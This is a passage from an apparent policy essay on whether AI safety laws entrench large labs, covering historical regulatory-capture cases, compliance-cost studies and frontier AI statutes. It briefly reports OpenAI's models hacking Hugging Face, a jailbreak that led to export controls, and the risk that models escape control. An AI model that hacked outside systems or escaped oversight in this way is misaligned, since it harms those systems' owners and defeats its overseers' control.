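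Passengers did get some benefits, because the board rewarded airlines for serving unprofitable routes and encouraged them to buy newer aircraft. How much passengers lost overall is less certain than the California fares suggest. After inflation, average prices per mile fell about as fast in the decade before Congress deregulated fares in 1978 (2.1% a year) as in the decade after (2.0% a year). Borenstein and Rose found that fares in 2011 were 26% lower than the board's old formula would have produced, a saving of about $31 billion that year. But the formula assumes planes are 55% full, and adjusting it to the 2011 figure of 83% eliminates the saving. That adjustment may go too far, since planes probably became fuller partly because of deregulation.

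The 1938 act also set up federal oversight of aviation safety, which later became the job of the Federal Aviation Administration. In 1978 Congress ended the control of routes and fares but kept the safety rules. Borenstein and Rose report little evidence that the two kinds of regulation affected each other much. Both sides of the argument about AI draw on this statute. Erickson compares Anthropic's proposals to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which asked whether a new service would hurt an existing airline. Amodei compares them to the Federal Aviation Administration, which asks whether an aircraft is fit to fly. A law on AI testing would resemble safety regulation as long as the officials who run it have no say over the number of competitors.

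### Ozone-depleting chemicals

DuPont's change of mind about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the most encouraging of the famous cases, although the company's motives are no clearer than the meatpackers'. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the world's largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health, then spent a decade opposing new limits.

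In September 1986 DuPont backed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrialised countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But in early March 1988, when three US senators reminded DuPont's chairman of the 1975 promise, he replied that the evidence didn't yet justify a halt. Later that month, after an international scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont announced that it would phase out production entirely.

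CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. Substitutes would cost several times as much, so nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), explain DuPont's turn toward regulation largely by this opportunity to sell substitutes. Some European officials suspected at the time that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives good reason to doubt that, since DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. DuPont also had a defensive reason to want a treaty. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 while European producers kept selling CFCs for them, and another law that applied only in the United States would have put DuPont further behind.

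The CFC limits grandfathered existing producers, much as the airline act had. The US Environmental Protection Agency divided the right to make CFCs among five companies according to how much each had made in 1986, so a newcomer could enter only by buying rights from one of them. Prices were bound to rise as the permitted quantity shrank, and in 1989 Congress taxed the chemicals, partly to recover the producers' windfall. The public still benefited enormously. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, the ozone layer was expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Grandfathering was a side effect of a rule meant to eliminate CFCs, and the production rights lost their value once production stopped.

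### Toys and cigarettes

Mattel's experience is closer to what AI labs are discussing, because it concerns mandatory testing. In 2007 the company recalled about two million Chinese-made toys because their paint contained too much lead. The American toy industry's trade association, whose members included Mattel, then called for mandatory federal testing. Its members had reason to want parents to trust toys again before Christmas. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 tightened the limits on lead, required independent laboratories to test products for children aged 12 and under, and made the industry's voluntary toy standard mandatory.

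The act let a manufacturer test products in its own laboratory if the regulator found that the laboratory protected consumers at least as well as an independent one and that managers couldn't influence the results. In 2009 the regulator approved several of Mattel's laboratories. Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law, could now test its own toys, while a carpenter who made toys had to pay an outside laboratory. If a set of tests costs $1,000 per design, it adds $10 to each toy if the carpenter makes a hundred, and a tenth of a cent if Mattel makes a million. Small producers organised as the Handmade Toy Alliance and lobbied for relief. The regulator repeatedly postponed parts of the testing, and in 2011 Congress relaxed the requirements for companies with sales of up to $1 million that made no more than 7,500 units of a product.

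Toys seem to have become safer. The regulator counted 172 toy recalls in fiscal year 2008 and 34 in fiscal year 2011, and recalls for lead fell from 19 to 4. But much of the testing was still on hold in those years, so stricter limits, import checks and frightened retailers probably explain much of the improvement. That weakens the case for the testing, which was the most expensive part of the law and hurt small makers most.

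Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, backed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes, restricted advertising and banned most flavours. The company sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States and had supported regulation of this kind for most of the decade. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", reasoning that smokers who see fewer advertisements will stay with the brand they know. The act also let products already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market but required the agency's permission for later ones.

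Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone examined Philip Morris's internal documents for *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005). They found that the company wanted above all to repair its poor reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. This motive was selfish, but different from the one its competitors alleged.

Marlboro had about 40% of the market when the act passed and held about the same share more than a decade later. This fits the prediction that the law would keep market shares from shifting, though Marlboro had been far ahead for years and might have kept its lead anyway. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to below 12% in the early 2020s. Smoking was already declining, and higher taxes and e-cigarettes contributed, so the act can account for only part of the drop.

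The requirement for permission mattered more once the agency extended it to e-cigarettes in 2016. Companies applied to sell millions of products, and the agency rejected most of them. The first e-cigarette it authorised, in October 2021, belonged to R.J. Reynolds, one of the competitors that had fought the 2009 act. Like the meatpackers who opposed the Bureau of Animal Industry, Reynolds had resisted a system that later gave it an advantage. A company's position on a bill is therefore an unreliable guide to who will benefit, because the company itself may guess wrong.

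### Facebook

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called in the Washington Post for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and the right to move one's data between services. Facebook was then under attack over its handling of personal data, and it stood to gain some goodwill and a single national standard in place of many state laws. In 2021 he told Congress that platforms should keep their legal protection for what users post only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful material. Critics replied that Facebook already had such systems and smaller sites would struggle to build them, although Zuckerberg had suggested that the standard should depend on a platform's size. Congress enacted neither proposal, so their effects can't be judged.

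A better test is FOSTA, a law that Facebook did help to pass, which made websites liable if they knowingly facilitated sex trafficking. Facebook broke with much of the technology industry to back the bill in late 2017, and it became law in April 2018. Craigslist, a much smaller company, had already closed its personal ads, saying it couldn't take the legal risk. A few weeks after the bill became law, Facebook announced a dating service. The timing is suspicious, but nobody has shown that Facebook backed the bill to help its dating service.

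The public gained little measurable benefit. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence only once, and that many of the sites that carried such advertisements had moved abroad, where investigators found them harder to reach. Facebook was still exposed to liability, as the Supreme Court of Texas ruled the same year that trafficking victims could sue it under a state law. FOSTA therefore seems to have burdened Facebook, but smaller sites more, and to have done little for the people it was meant to protect.

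### Which features went with which results

We can't tell from these cases how often incumbents' support for regulation ends badly. Writers on capture choose cases that look like capture, so they often cite the airlines and leave out uneventful successes. Kahn offers the car industry as a counterexample. It has many safety rules and is somewhat concentrated, but he doesn't think the rules are the main cause of the concentration. Writers also tend to overlook campaigns for regulation that failed. Kolko describes how large life insurance companies campaigned for federal regulation in the same years as the meatpackers. They never got it, and few people now cite their campaign.

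The effect of any one feature is also hard to isolate, because each law combined several. The 1906 meat act had secure funding, which helped the public, and let officials choose which plants to inspect, which helped the big packers. The airline act and the limits on CFCs both included grandfathering, with very different results for the public. The table is best read as a list of things to look for in a bill.

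| Feature of the law | Tended to go with | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Officials control entry and consider the harm to existing firms | Entrenchment | Airline routes |
| Existing firms or products keep rights that newcomers must apply for or buy | Entrenchment | The sixteen airlines of 1938; cigarettes on sale in February 2007; CFC production rights |
| Officials have wide discretion over whom to approve or serve | Entrenchment | Small packers that could not get an inspector, according to Newman; approval of Mattel's own laboratories |
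| The industry helps to write the standard | Entrenchment | The House version of the 1906 meat bill; the toy standard |
| The rule targets a harm that outsiders can measure | Public benefit | Lead in toys; production of CFCs |
| Enforcement has money that legislators can't easily withhold | Public benefit | The permanent budget for meat inspection; fees on tobacco companies |
| The rule also binds foreign competitors | Public benefit | The Montreal Protocol |
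| Safety officials have no say over the number of competitors | Public benefit | Aviation safety |
| Legislators return to correct side effects | Public benefit | The 1989 tax on CFCs; the 2011 relief for small toymakers |

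## How much do compliance costs favour large firms?

A compliance cost that doesn't grow with a company's size, like the cost of toy testing, takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI law costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 20% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 million, 2% for one that takes in $500 million, and 0.02% for one that takes in $50 billion.

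If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the smallest of the three pays nothing, but a company that crosses the threshold takes on the full $10 million cost at once. A company with revenue of $499 million and a profit margin of 10% makes about $50 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it needs about $600 million in revenue to make the same profit. Some companies might stay small on purpose or sell themselves to a larger one. But an AI company that doubles its revenue every year would grow from $500 million to $600 million in about three months, so the threshold matters mostly to companies that grow slowly.

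### What economists have measured

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much American employers pay their staff to follow government rules. The estimates combine data on the occupations in each workplace with data on the share of each occupation's work that is compliance. Between 2002 and 2014, compliance took 1.34% to 3.33% of the average firm's wage bill, and it totalled $239 billion across firms in 2014.

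The burden of compliance rises and then falls as firms grow. In the journal version, Trebbi and Zhang report that firms with around 500 employees spend a share of wages on compliance about 47% greater than the smallest firms do, and 18% greater than the largest do. By these figures, the largest firms' share is about a quarter greater than the smallest firms'. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three factors that the economists think may contribute: fixed costs, rules that apply in tiers, and uneven enforcement. Fixed costs would explain why the burden falls from mid-sized to large firms, and exemptions would explain why it is low for the smallest. An AI law with a revenue threshold should produce the same pattern, although a frontier developer with 500 employees may already be far above the threshold.

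The estimate leaves out what firms pay outside lawyers and accountants. According to a Cato Institute brief on the same research, industry surveys put that at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. By contrast, a study by the National Association of Manufacturers, NAM (2023), found that costs fall disproportionately on small businesses. It put the total cost of federal regulation at $3.079 trillion in 2022, about 13 times the 2014 figure from Trebbi and colleagues, so it must count far more than staff time. The association is also an industry lobby with a stake in the result.

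Economists have also closely studied one law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies handle personal data and has been enforced since 25 May 2018. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg visited more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France. They recorded which outside companies each site relied on for advertising, hosting, audience measurement and similar services. One week after enforcement began, sites used 15% fewer of these vendors and were more likely to keep the big ones. As a result, concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration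 rose.

By the end of 2018 both changes had vanished from Johnson and colleagues' overall figures. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, concentration was still 6.3% higher than before the law, compared with 25.3% higher in the first week. The fading is hard to interpret because regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have drifted back to their old vendors because the law seemed unlikely to be enforced. A strictly enforced law might have had a more lasting effect. The study also has no data on prices, so it can't show whether the websites paid more.

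The big vendors may have gained because websites worried about fines prefer vendors they trust to comply, regardless of how much those vendors spend on compliance. Exempting small vendors wouldn't remove this advantage. A hospital might prefer a famous lab's AI model to an exempt startup's for the same reason.

The most alarming result on the GDPR comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left when the law took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, so the missing apps included some that many people would have installed.

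In *Response* (2022), the Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns argue that Google caused much of the drop in apps. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed outdated apps on a larger scale than ever before. The number of apps began to fall almost two months before the GDPR took effect, with more than 116,000 disappearing in a single day. Apple's store, which was subject to the same law, shows no similar drop.

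This criticism seriously weakens the figure for departures. It is less clear how much of the fall in new apps Google's clean-up explains, though Kollnig and Binns point out that Google was also tightening its reviews and changing its search results. A survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues doesn't depend on the clean-up. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR therefore probably did deprive users of some apps, but far fewer than the headline figure suggests. A drop in the number of apps also doesn't by itself show that large developers gained on small ones.

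Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, looked at regulation as a whole. They used a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and estimates which industries each rule affects. New workplaces fell from 13.7% of the American total in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession. If regulation had caused this decline, the drop should have been steeper in the industries where regulation grew fastest. They found no significant relationship, and the decline occurred in heavily and lightly regulated industries alike. They also note that some rules may help newcomers. Hygiene rules, for instance, might make diners more willing to try an unfamiliar restaurant.

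An earlier study by Bailey and Thomas used very similar data but reached a different result. They found that 10% more regulation went with 0.5% fewer new firms, and that the link was stronger for small firms than for large ones. *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse, 2020) traced the conflict to a difference in measurement. Bailey and Thomas counted new firms, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok measured new workplaces as a share of existing ones. If regulation cuts that share from 4% to 2% in one industry and from 10% to 8% in another, both lose two percentage points, but the first loses half its new workplaces and the second a fifth. When Chambers and colleagues let the effect of regulation vary by industry and over time, they found that more regulation went with less dynamism, though such a flexible model is also more likely to show some link.

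The lack of a link across the whole economy does not rule out an AI law that favours large firms. Goldschlag and Tabarrok were estimating the net effect of all federal rules, and a statute that kept challengers out of one small market would barely change that estimate. The GDPR studies are closer to the AI case because they examine one law in one industry, but they mostly cover the first months, when companies were still guessing how strictly regulators would enforce it.

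### Estimates for AI laws

The best-known estimates of compliance costs under the EU's AI Act concern companies that make "high-risk" products, such as software that grades students, not frontier labs. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, a 2021 study for the European Commission put compliance at 17% of total AI investment costs. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that led the study, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. Tech Monitor quotes a further €71,400 a year for upkeep.

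In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller used such figures to estimate that compliance would cost a typical small or mid-sized firm up to €400,000. CEPS replied that he had misquoted its numbers and that far fewer products would count as high-risk than he assumed. Critics told Tech Monitor that most of these companies already have a quality system because of product safety law, so they would avoid the largest part of the cost.

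The shares are much lower for general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version of the rules then under negotiation. It assumes that each model needs five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months of internal testing, plus an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The last column of the table shows the results if the true costs were ten times as high.

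| Training compute (arithmetic operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment | Share if compliance cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% | about 13% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% | about 4% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% | about 2% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% | 0.7% |

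Between the top and bottom rows, investment grows about 33-fold while the compliance cost less than doubles. The opening example shows the same pattern on a larger scale.

The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and some of its choices make compliance look like a small share of training costs. It counts the full price of buying the chips, though a lab can reuse them for later models. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model with 10^25 operations in the tens of millions of euros. If the cost were €50 million, the same compliance work would be about 2% of it instead of 0.42%. The price of outside evaluations, about €101,000 to €410,000 per model, is a guess, because academics and non-profits did most of this work in 2023 and The Future Society had to infer from other regulated industries what a commercial market would charge.

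American estimates are rougher still. SB 53 is "very light-touch", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and the law firm ZwillGen says the bill left out the annual outside audits and shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, so it is little help in judging the burden on a lab.

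The US Commerce Department estimated the burden of a similar duty on frontier developers. Its proposed rule, which grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, would have required them to report to the government quarterly. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025) recounts in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that industry groups called this far too low. He shares their doubts about official figures, and notes that federal auditors once found an estimate that was too high by more than 12 million hours. He instead asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, which suggests that nobody has a reliable method yet.

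Rinehart again used chatbots to estimate the compliance work required by New York's RAISE Act, which also requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The estimates in his *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) range from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. Even the higher figure is about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The bill he tested required regular outside audits. New York has since brought the act closer to California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes, so his figures may well be too high for the version that takes effect in January 2027.

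### Can anyone at the frontier afford it?

Supporters of AI regulation often respond to the charge of entrenchment by saying that anyone who can pay for a frontier model can pay for compliance. They are right about fees, since compliance would take less than 1% of the investment in the largest models even if it cost ten times The Future Society's estimate. A bill of about a million euros also adds little to the obstacles newcomers already face, which Vipra and Korinek say include scarce chips, data and specialist staff.

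The reply is weaker for a company that hasn't already built a safety programme. The Future Society priced only what the law would add to the testing that leading labs were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matches a draft of the EU's detailed safety commitments with passages from the existing policies of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A challenger without such policies would have to pay for that groundwork as well as the additions. The reply also depends on training staying expensive. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model for €50 million, the model would still need thorough testing, which would take a larger share of the budget.

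Critics of the reply say that delay, legal risk and management time cost companies more than fees do. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* says that counting compliance costs alone misses uncertainty in the market and any disproportionate effect on small firms.

Delay can easily cost more than the tests. Under The Future Society's assumptions, internal testing of the largest model takes a little over five months and costs €644,000 in salaries. If a law kept the model off the market throughout testing, and investors wanted a 10% annual return on the €2 billion they had put in, the wait would cost nearly €90 million. That overstates the cost of idle capital, since the lab could use its chips to train the next model in the meantime. But even a tenth of that figure would be about six times the whole compliance bill, and the figure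 leaves out lost sales.

A large lab loses more money during such a wait, but it can keep selling its current model. A challenger that has $180 million in the bank and spends $30 million a month would end the wait with less than a month's money left. This risk comes from laws that delay a release. A duty to publish a safety policy wouldn't cause it, and a lab can do much of its testing during development.

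Legal risk can also weigh more on smaller companies. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Chambers and Partners' *The EU AI Act and General-Purpose AI*. The maximum fine is therefore 3% of turnover for a lab with a turnover of €50 billion, but 15% for one with a turnover of €100 million.

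There is little direct evidence on management time, but the German app developers' complaints offer some indirect evidence. When asked what made the GDPR hard to comply with, 85% named administrative burdens, 48% named additional costs, and 36% said they didn't know enough about the details. One had withdrawn several small apps because the legal position was so unclear. All of these developers had stayed in business, so those who gave up may have found compliance even harder.

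Maximum fines and developers' worries are a poor guide to whom regulators will pursue, though. In December 2020, France's data regulator issued the first GDPR penalties over website cookies, fining Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. The following July it fined the website of the newspaper Le Figaro €50,000. If AI regulators behave in the same way, the largest labs will pay most of the fines, though managers at a challenger just above the threshold may spend more of their time worrying about fines than managers at those labs do.

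## Do licensing, testing, transparency and liability entrench incumbents equally?

Each way of regulating AI imposes a different mix of fees, delay and legal risk, and these burdens affect large and small firms differently. Who gains from a law depends largely on five features: whether its cost rises with the size of the firm, whether it applies before or after release, how much discretion officials have, who writes the standards, and who is exempt. On most of these, licensing favors incumbents the most and disclosure the least, although a disclosure law can be too weak to do much for safety.

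### Licensing

The best-known proposal to license frontier AI came partly from people at the labs. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public. It called for safety standards for developers, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what labs were building, and a means of enforcement. For enforcement, it considered letting an authority punish violations, or requiring licences to deploy and potentially to develop frontier models. Seven of the 24 authors were affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though the paper notes that a listed author need not endorse every claim. It also warned that such rules could centralise power over AI and invite regulatory capture.

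Requiring a licence to develop a model would protect incumbents more than requiring one to deploy it. A new company that needs permission only for release can train a model first and use it to attract investors. If it needs permission to train, it must satisfy the regulator before it has a model to show, while an established lab can point to its record and fund itself from sales of earlier models.

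How far a rule entrenches incumbents also depends on what officials may consider. The Civil Aeronautics Board could refuse a new airline because it would hurt an existing one. Neither Anderljung and colleagues nor Amodei proposes a power like that for AI. But even an official who may consider only danger has to decide how much is acceptable, and there is little agreement about that for AI.

The US Department of Commerce made such a decision on 12 June 2026, the day after Amodei published his call for a stronger regulator. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate its users by nationality,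 so it disabled both models for everyone. The department relied on export controls, which are separate from the June executive order and its disclaimer about mandatory licensing.

The government's concern was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic called it narrow and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. If Anthropic is right, officials penalised one company for a weakness that several shared. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Amazon had flagged the vulnerability, and that industry and government had not agreed how severe a jailbreak must be to justify action. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that an agreed severity scale might have prevented the export controls.

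The episode hurt one of the largest labs, which is evidence against the view that official discretion reliably serves them. But it offers newcomers little reassurance. Anthropic and OpenAI each got an informal go-ahead from the government before widely releasing their next models, after dealing with several agencies that sometimes disagreed, though the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. Both companies have lawyers and lobbyists for such negotiations, while a company with thirty staff may have neither.

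The regulator's budget can also affect whether testing favours incumbents. Axios reports that the federal centre that tests AI models has an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year. An office that short of money has to choose whose model to examine first, and in Newman's account of meat inspection, it was the small packers who went without inspection.

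### Testing and audits

Besides a power to block dangerous models, the framework that Amodei's company published in June 2026 would require developers to publish regular reports on their overall risk and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of those reports and of the developer's own tests. Developers would also have to secure their whole development environment against outside attackers and their own staff. Fines would depend on global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. Amodei wants the government's power confined to the four dangers he lists, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce order, which came a day later, is the kind of decision those protections would have to cover.

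A testing law that lets officials block a release differs from a licence mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. A licence keeps a model off the market until someone approves it, so a backlog stops releases, whereas under the testing law a developer that has finished its tests can go ahead unless someone intervenes. The licence is safer when the regulator is slow, but much harder on a company that is running out of cash. A bill could compromise by giving officials, say, 30 days to object.

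Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University argue that mandatory testing would have little effect on Anthropic, which already builds safety tests into its development, but would burden startups, universities and open-source developers. The point about Anthropic is plausible, but the framework would exempt nearly all startups and universities, because few of them earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion a year on AI research.

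The spending test does cover an important group of newcomers, well-funded companies with no revenue yet. If such a company had raised several billion dollars and was training a very large model, California's law would require little of it, while Anthropic's framework would apply in full once the company had spent more than $1 billion on research. There is a good safety reason to cover these companies, because an unsold model can still be stolen or escape control. But they are also among the few that could overtake Anthropic.

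Illinois has gone further than any other state towards mandatory testing. Its SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in July 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference from California and New York, which require no such audit.

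The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements for a safety framework, which the developer writes itself. This helps smaller companies, because they can write a framework that suits their size instead of copying Google's. It is also the audit's main weakness, because a lab that promises less gives the auditor less to check. The auditor cannot stop a release, so the law shouldn't cause the delays that threaten companies with little cash.

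Auditors may be scarce. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the 2028 start gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Existing labs have the same period to prepare. A developer that reaches the revenue threshold later has 90 days, though it can see this coming from its revenue and start early. If only a few organisations can do audits, they may be busy with their largest clients when a newcomer needs one.

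The rules on who may audit affect competition as well as safety. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude the few groups that know frontier models well, because many of them have worked with the labs, while loose rules would let a lab choose a friendly auditor. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications after Anthropic and others raised concerns. The legislators also required large developers to fund the scheme through proportional fees, which should be easier on a company just over the threshold than a flat fee.

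One clear advantage of compulsory audits over voluntary ones is that a lab can't negotiate away the rules for auditors' access, which Illinois sets by statute. By contrast, when OpenAI let outside researchers study how its models had hacked Hugging Face, it limited them to a period of 18 days, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local.

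### Transparency

California's SB 53 assigns duties by developer size. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks of internal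 use, normally every three months.

A smaller frontier developer has much less to do. It must publish a short report with each new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) stresses that this duty is not limited to companies above $500 million. For a small company, the report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and contact details, and someone could write it in an afternoon. The company must also report critical safety incidents.

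The law lets large developers design their own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies while giving government the means to check their claims. Incumbents shaped the standard in one sense, because according to the act's findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. That resembles the former congressional staffer's warning about companies writing their own habits into law. But a newcomer can write a different framework and so doesn't have to match an incumbent's spending.

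*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that some startups dispute that a $500 million threshold spares them from higher compliance burdens. It urges legislators to look at what companies actually experience, but gives no figures. It is hard to find any direct burden that SB 53 places on a company below both thresholds, though the company's customers may ask for the same documents that large labs publish.

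New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect in January 2027, use California's thresholds and impose similar duties to publish. They give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois also requires an anonymous channel for employees' warnings, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

Penalties under these laws favour the largest companies. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. New York and Illinois can fine companies $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but about 0.0015% for Anthropic, at the $65 billion a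 year that Kahn reported. The fines in Anthropic's own framework would avoid this problem because they would grow with revenue.

Light requirements also have limited effects. In August 2026 a state official told a hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local. SB 53 probably does little to entrench incumbents, but partly because it requires so little of anyone.

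### What a compute threshold counts

The main American and European texts draw the line in different places.

| Text | Training compute | Size test | Outside evaluation | Deadline for serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the main duties | Not required | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million revenue | Not required | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
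| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the main duties | Annual audit from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Not required in every case | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | $500 million AI revenue, or $1 billion AI research spending | Published independent review | Promptly | Tied to global revenue |

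The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 turned out to matter. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed much higher figures. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 as a law for developers like itself, but most of its new models fell below the law's main threshold.

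SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run plus any the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. A lab that keeps improving the same model may therefore cross the threshold without doing one enormous run. This doesn't seem to fix the law's shortcoming here, because Anthropic has said that its figures include the later stages of training, according to the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

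Anthropic may well remain covered as a company. One commenter on that post pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding 10^26. A single such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But the duties apply to its frontier models, so Anthropic needn't publish risk assessments for a Claude model below that threshold. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

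Four invented developers show how differently the thresholds can work. The table assumes that each of them sells in California and in Europe.

| Developer | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: best model 3 × 10^25, revenue $100 million, research spending $200 million | Nothing | Full duties | Nothing |
| Newcomer with rich investors: model of 2 × 10^26, no revenue, research spending $2 billion | Short public report and incident reports | Full duties | Full duties |
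| Efficient large lab: several models at 5 × 10^25, revenue $50 billion | Nothing | Full duties | Full duties |
| The same lab with one more model at 2 × 10^26 | Full duties, for that one model | Full duties, for all models | Full duties, for all models |

A compute threshold meant to spare newcomers from publishing risk assessments can also exempt an incumbent that trains its models efficiently. If a large lab matches a competitor's model with a fifth of the compute, it could fall below the threshold while the competitor has to publish.

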